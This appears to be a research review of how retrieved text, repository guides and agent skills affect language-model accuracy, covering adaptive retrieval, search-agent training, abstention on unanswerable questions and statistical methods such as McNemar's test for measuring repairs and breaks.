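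On single-fact questions, the simple estimate did at least as well as the purpose-built methods with a fraction of the compute. The clearest case was TriviaQA, where accuracy was 63.6% without searching and 61.0% with a search for every question. Using the entropy threshold to search for only 22% of the questions raised accuracy to 65.0%. This comparison slightly favors the simple estimates, because the researchers trained several classifiers on each estimate's scores and reported the best one.

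On the harder questions, the best purpose-built methods were about 4 points ahead, though the researchers call the results comparable. The entropy threshold triggered a search for almost all of these questions, so it amounted to always searching once. DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG could search again with a new query after finding the first fact. Their lead doesn't show that they recognised what the model knew, and DRAGIN did poorly when the researchers tested that directly.

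### When the decision pays off

An adaptive method may beat a system that always reads five passages and still be no better than one that always reads two. Dong and colleagues therefore compared the confidence rule with the best policy that ignores the question and has the same limit on the average number of passages per question. If the limit is half a passage, for example, that policy might read one passage for a random half of the questions.

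The most that any such rule can gain follows from the repair rate $r$, the break rate $b$ and closed-book accuracy $A$. An ideal chooser is right whenever either way of answering is right. It therefore beats never adding text by the repaired share of all questions, $(1-A)\,r$, and always adding text by the broken share, $A\,b$. Its lead over the better of the two is

$$\text{largest possible gain} = \min\big((1-A)\,r,\; A\,b\big)$$

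If added text almost never breaks an answer, always adding it is nearly ideal and there is little to decide.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on about 2,000 questions per setting. The passages came either from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. In the table, "repaired" and "broken" are shares of all questions, measured with five passages. The gains are in percentage points over the best simple policy. The last column also penalizes the confidence rule for the time its closed-book answers take, with a limit of two passages.

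| Questions, model and source | Repaired | Broken | Gain, limit of half a passage | Gain, limit of two passages | Gain at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 33.7% | 3.7% | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 44.3% | 2.1% | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO (web searches), 8B, pool | 18.9% | 2.8% | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 14.7% | 13.2% | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
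| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 16.9% | 8.4% | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 9.2% | 15.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 12.3% | 12.5% | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

With a limit averaging half a passage per question, the rule did best in every setting because it gave passages to the questions most likely to need them. With a limit of two passages, it was clearly best only on Wikipedia, where retrieval turned many right answers into wrong ones. Even there, its largest gain was 5.1 points out of a possible 13.2. The larger model's gain on Natural Questions fell from 3.5 points to 0.6 when the researchers counted only exact matches, so the only solid evidence of a large gain comes from the 8B model on TriviaQA.

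Closed-book confidence was also a poor guide to how much to read. The test paired a question whose answer the added text corrected with one whose answer it made wrong, and measured how often the corrected question had the lower confidence. Chance is 50%. The figure was 63–74% for adding a first passage, but 44–58% for going from one passage to five. The search engine's similarity scores did better on that second step in two of the three pool settings (69% and 61%), which makes them a better candidate for choosing how much to read.

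The closed-book answer also takes time. If it takes $T_0$, and searching and answering with $k$ passages takes $T_k$, the rule saves time only when it skips a share of questions larger than

$$\frac{T_0}{T_k}$$

For the 8B model on the TriviaQA pools, a closed-book answer took 107 milliseconds and an answer with one passage took 146, so the rule would have to skip 73% of searches to break even on time. With a limit of two passages, it skipped 19%. On Wikipedia, it skipped the search for 61% of the TriviaQA questions and kept its gain. The researchers timed one question at a time, and a system that processes many together might spend less time on the extra answer.

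*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) tested using a threshold on a model's stated confidence to decide when to search, a method that works even when developers can't see token probabilities. It reduced the number of searches but didn't save tokens, and its advantage over always searching varied with the model and the questions.

### Letting the model ask for a search

In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), the prompt allowed Llama 3.1 8B to write a search query while working on a mathematics problem, with no threshold for when to search. When the model wrote a query, the software searched a collection of mathematical text and added the results to the reasoning trace.

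| Test | No retrieval | Search before starting | Search when the model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.1% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 50.6% |

On MATH-500, the model got 63.7% of problems right when it chose not to search, compared with 44.2% on all 500 problems without retrieval. Shakya and colleagues read this 19.5-point gap as a sign that the decision reflects what the model can do, but the problems on which it didn't search were also easier. It searched on 14.0% of problems at the lowest difficulty level and 60.4% at the highest.

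By the paper's counts, retrieval helped on 25 MATH-500 problems and hurt on 25, so searching gained nothing overall. The whole improvement of 6.4 points, or 32 problems, must have come from the roughly 306 problems where the model didn't search. It solved about 195 of those and would have solved about 163, or 53%, without the option to search. So easier problems account for roughly 9 of the 19.5 points.

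The other 10 points came without any retrieved text. The two runs used different instructions, which may have changed how the model reasoned. The decision not to search is still a useful sign that an answer is likely to be right, but it doesn't show that skipping the search made it right.

Searching did sometimes give the model a fact it lacked. Asked to factor $x^8 + 3x^4 - 4$ without retrieval, it assumed that $x^4 + 4$ couldn't be factored further and gave the wrong answer. When it could search, it looked up $x^4 + 4$, found the factors and solved the problem.

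### Training models to search while they reason

Instructions alone don't teach a model to write good queries or to use the results well. Since 2025, researchers have trained models for this with reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt a task many times and adjusts its weights to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, use this procedure:

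1. The model reasons about the question and, if it needs a fact, writes a query between two markers.
2. The software pauses the model, runs the search and adds the top three passages to the context.
3. The model continues reasoning and can search again, until it answers or reaches a limit.
4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
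5. The training algorithm updates the weights using only the tokens that the model wrote, leaving out the retrieved text.

The text of the passages is left out of the training objective so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. This raised average accuracy over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. Nobody has to write example searches, a point that *ReSearch* (2025), a similar method from the same month, also emphasises.

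The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% without retrieval and 30.4% with one search. The gap between 30.4% and the 43.1% scored by the model trained to search overstates the value of learning to search, because the model with one search had no training on these questions. Reinforcement learning without search raised accuracy from 18.1% to 27.6%, probably in part by teaching the model to give short answers in the expected form.

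Rewarding a model only for its final answer doesn't discourage unnecessary searches. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model trained this way. After 50 training steps, it searched on nearly every question, including those it could answer without searching. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for each search, the model also stopped making searches it needed, and its accuracy collapsed.

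Their solution sets the penalty separately for each question. During training, the model attempts the question several times with search switched off and several times with it on. If it succeeds often enough without search, every search in a correct attempt costs a small amount $\alpha$. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty for an attempt with $N$ searches is

$$\alpha \,\max(0,\; N - N_{\min})$$

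where $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt. Unclear cases carry no penalty. The system has to repeat this check throughout training because the model changes. The share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300. The penalties also start only after accuracy has stopped improving, so that the model learns to search before it learns to hold back.

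The table shows average accuracy and searches per question over seven question sets, for two sizes of Qwen2.5 model. HiPRAG, another 2026 method, rewards or penalises individual search steps.

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches | 7B accuracy | 7B searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 23.1% | 0 | 29.1% | 0 |
| Jin and colleagues | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
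| Tang and colleagues | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

At the larger size, HiPRAG was slightly more accurate but searched more than twice as often.

Newer work addresses longer searches, where one reward at the end gives little information about which query helped. *LOTAPO* (2026) estimates each turn's contribution from complete attempts. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports average gains of 3.9% on single-fact questions, 35.9% on questions that combine facts and 27.9% on deep research tasks. It also reports that two earlier methods became unstable when the limit rose to 32 searches, and that one of them ended up searching less than once per question.

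*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that nearly all published results are for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from older families. These results show that the training works, but not how the largest commercial models decide when to search.

### Questions that no search can answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a needed detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A model handles an unanswerable question correctly if it declines to give a definite answer or points out the problem. For the last group,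 asking the user for the missing detail would also resolve the problem.

Nine models answered questions with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The average rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones, calculated from the models' individual scores, fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, so the harm was usually modest.

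Reasoning mainly made searching more expensive. The researchers measured the cost per correct response, counting generated tokens, input tokens and search calls. Raising reasoning effort from low to high in o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, nearly tripled this cost. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. A deep research version of the same model cost about 220 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search.

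The effect also built up over a conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight earlier ones. The model became less likely to decline an unanswerable final question if the earlier ones were answerable, while its abstention rate stayed about the same or improved slightly if they were unanswerable.

The retrieved text explains part of the problem, since documents rarely state that something is unknown. Models declined to answer unanswerable questions only 16–20% of the time when every relevant retrieved document suggested an answer, compared with 89–99% when every one indicated that there was no answer. The questions in the two groups differ, so the documents may not account for the whole gap. Adding artificial documents indicating that a question had no answer to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked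 them too low.

Instructions helped more. Telling six models that they could decline to answer raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good refusals raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%.

The usual training reward discourages abstention. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes search agents that receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and adds declining as an allowed final response. Under the usual reward, a guess that is right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer scored $-1$ and declining still scored 0, a guess would score $p - (1 - p)$ on average, which is better than declining only when $p$ is above one half.

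An unnecessary search can also make a model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, missed 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without search once they were given misleading results.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stopped querying a source after judging that it kept failing. An agent's stated confidence also isn't a dependable signal for when to stop. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far alone.

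## Do written instructions and notes help AI agents?

Written instructions help an AI agent when they supply a procedure that the agent doesn't know and can't work out from the files it has. Developers now add two kinds of instructions to an agent's context. A repository guide, usually a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, covers one software project, including its layout, test commands and coding conventions. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for a type of task, such as building a pivot table. Both contain directions, whereas a retrieved passage usually contains facts.

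### Repository guides

Makers of coding agents recommend repository guides, and over 60,000 public projects had one by early 2026. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested these guides on real software tasks, in which an agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects without guides and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. Four coding agents attempted the tasks without a guide, with a guide that a model had written using the agent's recommended setup command, or, where one existed, with the developers' guide. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over the four agents.

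| Tasks | No guide | Model-written guide | Developers' guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular projects | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| Less-known projects | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, concluded that guides tend to reduce success. A revised version reports that neither the small losses nor the small gain in success is statistically significant, but the increase in cost is. Model-written guides raised the cost per task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and developers' guides raised it by about 19%.

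Agents cost more to run with a guide because they followed it. They ran uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the guide mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and they also ran more tests and read more files. But the overviews in most guides didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

One likely reason is that the guides repeated what agents could already read in the project. When the researchers deleted all other documentation and example code, model-written guides raised success by an average of 2.7% and did better than developer-written ones. Guides may therefore help more in projects with little documentation.

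*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether the way an agent receives the guide matters. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) attempted 15 tasks from three projects, and Codex (with GPT-5.5) attempted 17. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times per condition, for 288 scored runs.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 53.3% | 58.8% |
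| The full guide, always in context | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is significant, but the study could easily have missed a real one. Khatri estimates that a study of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The failures are more informative. Khatri read the attempts that had failed only one to four tests, where one more fact might have made the difference. In one, the agent was asked to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, the agent built a whole optimisation step with a bug in it. A list of project conventions would not have prevented these errors of design and execution. When Khatri reran two of the near misses with both agents, the guide never turned a failure into a pass.

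A guide can still save effort. One project's guide included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the guide and 2.4 times with it, and finished in about a quarter less time. These results come from only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

### How SkillsBench tests skills

A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. When a session starts, the harness that runs the agent loads only the name and short description of each skill into the context. The model then either opens the full instructions or works without them.

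*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how skills affect agents' performance on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance and cybersecurity. Contributors wrote the task descriptions by hand and supplied reference solutions. A program, not a judge model, checks whether each result is right. Skills may not contain a task's answer, filenames or values, and reviewers and an automated audit check for leaks. Each of 18 model-harness combinations attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which people had selected and reviewed.

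Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points depending on the combination. On one task, finding flood risks in river data, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. The skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses, while agents without it improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution.

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases the researchers examined, the skill prescribed a more complicated method than the task needed, replaced an approach the model handled better by itself, or led the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. Tasks with the most extensive documentation gained only 0.7 points, compared with 14.5 to 21.5 for tasks with shorter documentation, although the first group had only five tasks.

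### Skills that agents write for themselves

In another test, Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills installed.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
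| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written ones lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. In the February 2026 version of the benchmark, self-written skills had lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average across five agents. The procedure changed along with the models and tasks, so the larger drop doesn't show that newer models write worse instructions. In the earlier version, the agent wrote down what it knew and then solved the task itself. In the later one, the session that solved the task had none of the writer's reasoning and had to find the skills on its own.

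In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. An unopened skill can hardly lower a score below the no-skills baseline, so something else must have lowered the scores in such runs. The researchers chose the audited runs for their extreme results, so these runs may not be typical. The table therefore doesn't show how good the self-written skills were.

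When agents did use skills, a mistake in the skill could determine the result. One self-written skill for measuring a scanned object treated the coordinates as millimetres, and both attempts gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The maintainers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so this example is less clear. The clearest success for self-written skills came from a leak, because the writing session had listed the exact faulty parts of the program, which effectively gave away the answers to that task.

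*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of the text itself, because agents opened the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs. On investment-management tasks scored from 0 to 1, eight models averaged 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with curated skills and 0.371 with skills they had written earlier in the same run. Writing their own skills doubled the median number of tokens per task. This resembles the 2020 experiment with BERT, in which retrieved text helped and generated text didn't.

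### Choosing from a library

In curated tests, a person has already picked the relevant skills, so the agent doesn't have to. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) propose in *SkillBuffBench* to measure this selection step by comparing curated skills with skills chosen automatically from an installed library. Their paper describes the design and the first four tasks but reports no results, as the runs were still in progress.

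Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had already measured much of the loss in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the right skills progressively harder to find, using a collection of about 34,000 public skills.

| What Claude Opus 4.6 received | Pass rate | Gain over no skills |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 |
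| Curated skills, loaded by choice | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| Curated skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| A search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| A search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | – |

When the agent had to search for skills itself, more than three-quarters of the gain disappeared, even though the collection contained the right ones. Another problem was that Claude often didn't load skills that were already installed. It loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs when no others were installed, and in 31% when distractors were present. When the collection lacked the curated skills, two other models did slightly worse than with no skills at all. Kimi K2.5 passed 19.8% of tasks instead of 21.8%, and Qwen3.5 passed 19.7% instead of 20.5%.

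Agents seem to overlook skills more often than they pick wrong ones. In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance dropped most when the library grew from one skill to ten, and changed little from there up to 30. In most failed runs, the agent opened no skill. Much larger libraries do cause wrong choices. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes a controlled test in which selection accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.

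Loading a full skill library into context works worse than retrieving a few skills. In *EconSkills* (2026), agents looking up economic data on live websites succeeded on 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 28.3% with five retrieved skills and 11.4% with the full library in context.

Adapting retrieved skills to the task can recover some of the loss. Liu and colleagues let Claude explore the task first and then rewrite the skills. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no curated skills, retrieval with this rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

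### Why skills helped more than repository guides

SkillsBench accepted 87 of 400 submissions, and its criteria excluded tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance. It therefore shows how much instructions can add when an agent lacks a procedure, but not how often agents lack one. The studies of repository guides instead used ordinary changes to real projects, whether or not the guide was relevant to them.

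Liu and colleagues also argue that the curated skills fit their tasks too closely. For a similar flooding task, three skills supplied the interface for downloading water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days, which together come close to a full solution. Li and colleagues' rules require a skill to serve a whole class of problems. But only a small gain remained after Liu and colleagues removed the curated skills, which suggests that much of the benefit depends on a close match between skill and task.

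Results for software also agree more closely than the headline figures do. In the February version of SkillsBench, curated skills added 51.9 points on healthcare tasks but only 4.5 on software engineering, where models already know most of the standard procedures. The software gain is not far from the 2.4 points that developers' guides added.

Skills can also contain working programs. In the investment tasks, curated skills raised scores by 0.278 for portfolio construction and 0.218 for risk management, and the skills for both included tested scripts for the calculations. Scores didn't improve for extracting figures from company filings, which needs little calculation. Bek and colleagues note that a model asked to copy a table of 900 numbers into a tool introduces small errors that change which portfolio is calculated as best, so their scripts take the numbers directly from the task data.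 However, agents without skills also lacked the financial tools, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of better software.

A person doesn't have to write a skill if the knowledge in it comes from outside the model. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) describes a system that automatically turns material made by people into skills. Agents averaged 56.8% across several kinds of work with these skills and 45.0% without them.

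### Notes refined over many attempts

The SkillsBench agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they could use only the task files and what the model had learned in training. An agent that has attempted the task also knows which command failed and which result passed the check, so its notes can contain information that the model didn't have.

Several experiments found gains from building notes up gradually:

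- **Evidence in stages.** In *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model wrote skills from records of earlier work. Agents scored 27.5 on spreadsheet tasks when the model had processed the records in stages, but 13.5 when it had processed them all at once. On customer-service tasks, the scores were 55.8 and 45.0. The model had probably trained on the staged method, which would favour it.
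- **Repeated revision.** In *MIND-Skill* (2026), eight rounds of revision raised task completion by 7.7 points on normal tasks and 6.7 on harder ones, mostly in the first three rounds.
- **Practice on the same task.** In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), an agent controlling a simulated robot revised its skill after further successful attempts. The second revision raised first-try success from 58% to 70% and cut the average time from 47 to 30 minutes, though not every revision helped.

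The researchers tested the robot on the tasks it had practised, so its gains don't show that the notes would help with new ones. *SkillBoost* (2026) describes this as a form of overfitting, in which revised skills record quirks of the attempts they came from. *SkillEvolBench* (2026) tested for it by freezing the notes and giving agents new tasks, some of which required combining skills. The notes helped with tasks close to the original ones but did not reliably become reusable skills.

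Notes can also go out of date as an agent gains new tools. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) added tools, skills and specialist helper agents in stages while agents kept their earlier notes. The benefit of those notes varied widely between stages. Even without notes, performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.8% as the skill library grew, although the library still contained the skills those tasks needed.

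## How can you test whether added context helps?

You can test whether added text helps by running the same model on the same questions four times, changing only the added text. Between runs, you can count how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, because the change in accuracy gives only the difference between these counts.

### Four runs of the same questions

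The model answers the same questions closed-book, then with the text the system normally adds, then with oracle context, and then with irrelevant text of the same length as the system's text. Each comparison between runs tests something different.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| System's text minus closed-book | The total effect of the added text |
| Oracle minus closed-book | How much this reader gains when it has the right text |
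| Oracle minus system's text | What failed searches, poor packing and distractors cost |
| Irrelevant text minus closed-book | The effect of a longer input, whatever its subject |
| System's text minus irrelevant text | The effect of the text's content |

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, combines three of the scores into the share of the possible gain that a system achieves:

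$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{system}} - S_{\text{closed-book}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{closed-book}}}$$

If two systems both score 60% with added text, but their models score 10% and 50% closed-book, the text raised the first system's score by 50 points and the second's by 10.

The share of the possible gain is meaningful only when oracle context clearly beats closed-book answering. Oracle context also isn't a strict upper limit, since the marked evidence may leave out a helpful neighbouring sentence. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, Cengiz (2026) tested search methods on 300 questions from Polish law exams. The model got 278 right closed-book, 283 with the governing article and 289 with one of the search methods. The formula gives 220% of the possible gain, which is just noise because oracle context added only five correct answers.

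### Choosing the irrelevant text

The irrelevant text has to be as long as the text the system adds, and this is easy to get wrong. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 199 questions from Bangladesh's bar exams, in Bangla and English. Their first irrelevant control was about a quarter of the intended length, so comparing it with retrieved law would have mixed the effect of relevance with the effect of length. They rebuilt it from other legal sections, with a median length of 2,000 characters, compared with 2,002 for the retrieved text.

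The irrelevant text also must not contain the answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) used irrelevant documents within 10% of the evidence's length and excluded any that contained the correct answer or the model's own earlier wrong answer. Ordinary text is a better control than whitespace or masked tokens, which can themselves hurt performance.

Even a well-matched control measures the effect only in the setup tested. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing hard distractors with unrelated passages raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 4.5 points when passages were 50 words long, but did not raise it when they were 80 words long.

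A stricter control replaces one passage and keeps the rest. Mahadi and colleagues wrote 150 new questions and gave the models five sections of one act with each question, including the section that governs the answer. They then swapped that section for another from the same act. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in all four orders of the answer options.

| Model | No law | Governing section and four others | Five others |
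|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 27.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57.3 | 76.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0 | 84.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.7 | 94.0 | 79.3 |

Gemma's whole gain depended on the governing section. The smallest Qwen model gained 18.7 points from the supplied law but kept 10.7 of those points without the governing section, perhaps because neighbouring sections help rule out some options. Comparing only with closed-book answers would have made the governing section's effect on that model look more than twice as large.

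The choice of retriever can also change the conclusion. Mahadi and colleagues tested whether extra training on Bangladeshi law made models gain more from retrieved law on the bar exams. On the English questions, the gain from retrieval was larger after training for three of the six models with keyword search and for five with dense retrieval. Three of those five increases were under one point, so the number of models with a larger gain was a fragile result, and the researchers averaged the two retrievers. On the 150 questions where they supplied the governing section of law, they detected no increase in the gain for any model.

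### What has to stay the same

The instruction, the heading above the added text, the position of the question, the answer format and the length limit should be identical in every run, because even the heading can affect the results. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same ten earlier messages from a chat, labelled either as retrieved memories or as earlier turns. When the messages were labelled as memories, models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, including in replies that didn't need it.

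The prompt's instructions also affect accuracy. Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model fell from 12.0% to 9.0% accuracy when the prompt presented the passages as reference material without telling the model to use them.

An instruction to answer from the text below makes no sense in a closed-book run, where there is no text. Mahadi and colleagues told the models in every run to use the supplied law when it was relevant, and in the closed-book run they replaced the law with a note that no context was provided. If a system must answer only from its documents, the closed-book run needs a different instruction. Its developers should also run that instruction with the documents attached, so they can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instruction.

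### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions closed-book and then again with retrieved passages. These invented results show how many questions fall into each combination.

| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The passages repaired 24 of 80 wrong answers, a repair rate of 30%, and broke 18 of 120 right ones, a break rate of 15%. Accuracy rose from 60% to 63%, a net gain of only six questions even though 42 outcomes changed.

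McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such a gain could easily be chance. It ignores the 158 questions whose outcome stayed the same, since they can't favour either run. If the passages made no difference overall, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $F$ repaired answers and $B$ broken ones, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

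$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(F,B)} \binom{F+B}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{F+B}$$

For 24 repairs and 18 breaks, $p$ is 0.44, so a split at least this uneven would occur 44% of the time by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example with 8 repairs and 1 break, where $p$ is 0.039.

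A quicker version, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|F-B|-1)^2}{F+B}$$

and calls the result significant when it exceeds 3.84. Here it is 25/42, or 0.60.

The same net gain can be significant when fewer answers change. Six repairs and no breaks would also raise accuracy by 3 points, but $p$ would be 0.03. With 42 changed answers, the split would have to reach 28 to 14, a gain of 7 points. The smallest significant gain is roughly

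$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $d$ is the share whose outcome changed. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, had a $d$ of about 0.25. They report that a test would need a lead of 9.4 points with 108 questions, 5.5 with 322 and 2.2 with 1,985. Even these sizes are optimistic for planning, because a true effect exactly that large would reach significance only about half the time.

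The sample size in the formula is the number of separate questions. Mahadi and colleagues produced 127,360 scored rows from the 199 exam questions by varying languages, answer orders, retrieval conditions and training runs. They still used 199 as the sample size, because a hard question stays hard in every repetition.

### Changes that happen without any new text

A model's answers can change between runs of the same prompt. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on one run and 8 on a rerun, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of them.

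Repair and break counts therefore include some changes that the added text didn't cause. Running the closed-book condition twice shows how many to expect. If the two closed-book runs in the worked example differed on 30 questions, most of the 42 changes with passages could be variation between runs.

### Corrections and errors in political texts

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, counted changes for better and for worse when they added context to a classification task. A model had to mark which of 19 values, such as tradition or personal security, a sentence from a news article or manifesto expressed. The added context was either the rest of the document or short retrieved definitions and guidelines about the values. The table shows results for DeBERTa-v3-base, a small model they trained on the task.

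| Added text | Sentences whose labels changed | Of those, became fully correct | Of those, stopped being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 52.8% | 25% | 18% |
| Retrieved definitions | 46.5% | 23% | 20% |

The remaining changed sentences were wrong both before and after. The document corrected about 13% of all sentences and introduced errors in about 10%, while the definitions corrected about 11% and introduced errors in about 9%. Retrieval therefore produced a modest average gain, but nearly as many new errors as corrections.

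Given a document and a definition of societal security, the model correctly applied that label to a minister's argument that living standards depend on immigration. But it wrongly applied the label to a commissioner's remark in the same document about handling irregular arrivals better, which it had classified correctly without the definition.

Yeste and Rosso also replaced the retrieved entries with random ones from the same collection. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and weighted every value equally. With full documents, DeBERTa scored 0.285 without entries, 0.311 with random ones and 0.314 with retrieved ones, so random entries helped almost as much as retrieved ones. The researchers had retrained it with the random entries, which let it learn the definitions as a fixed part of its input. Gemma 3 12B, which had no training on the task, gained 0.001 from random entries and another 0.020 from retrieved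 ones. Without the test of random entries, both models would have seemed to benefit from good retrieval.

### Common faults

**Questions the model has already learned.** If the questions or their answers were in the training data, closed-book accuracy is high and retrieval can add little. In Cengiz's exam test, the model got 92.7% right closed-book, though it may have done so partly by eliminating options, since each question had only three. The methods differed more when the model had to name the governing article. It got 47.0% right closed-book and 70.3% with oracle context.

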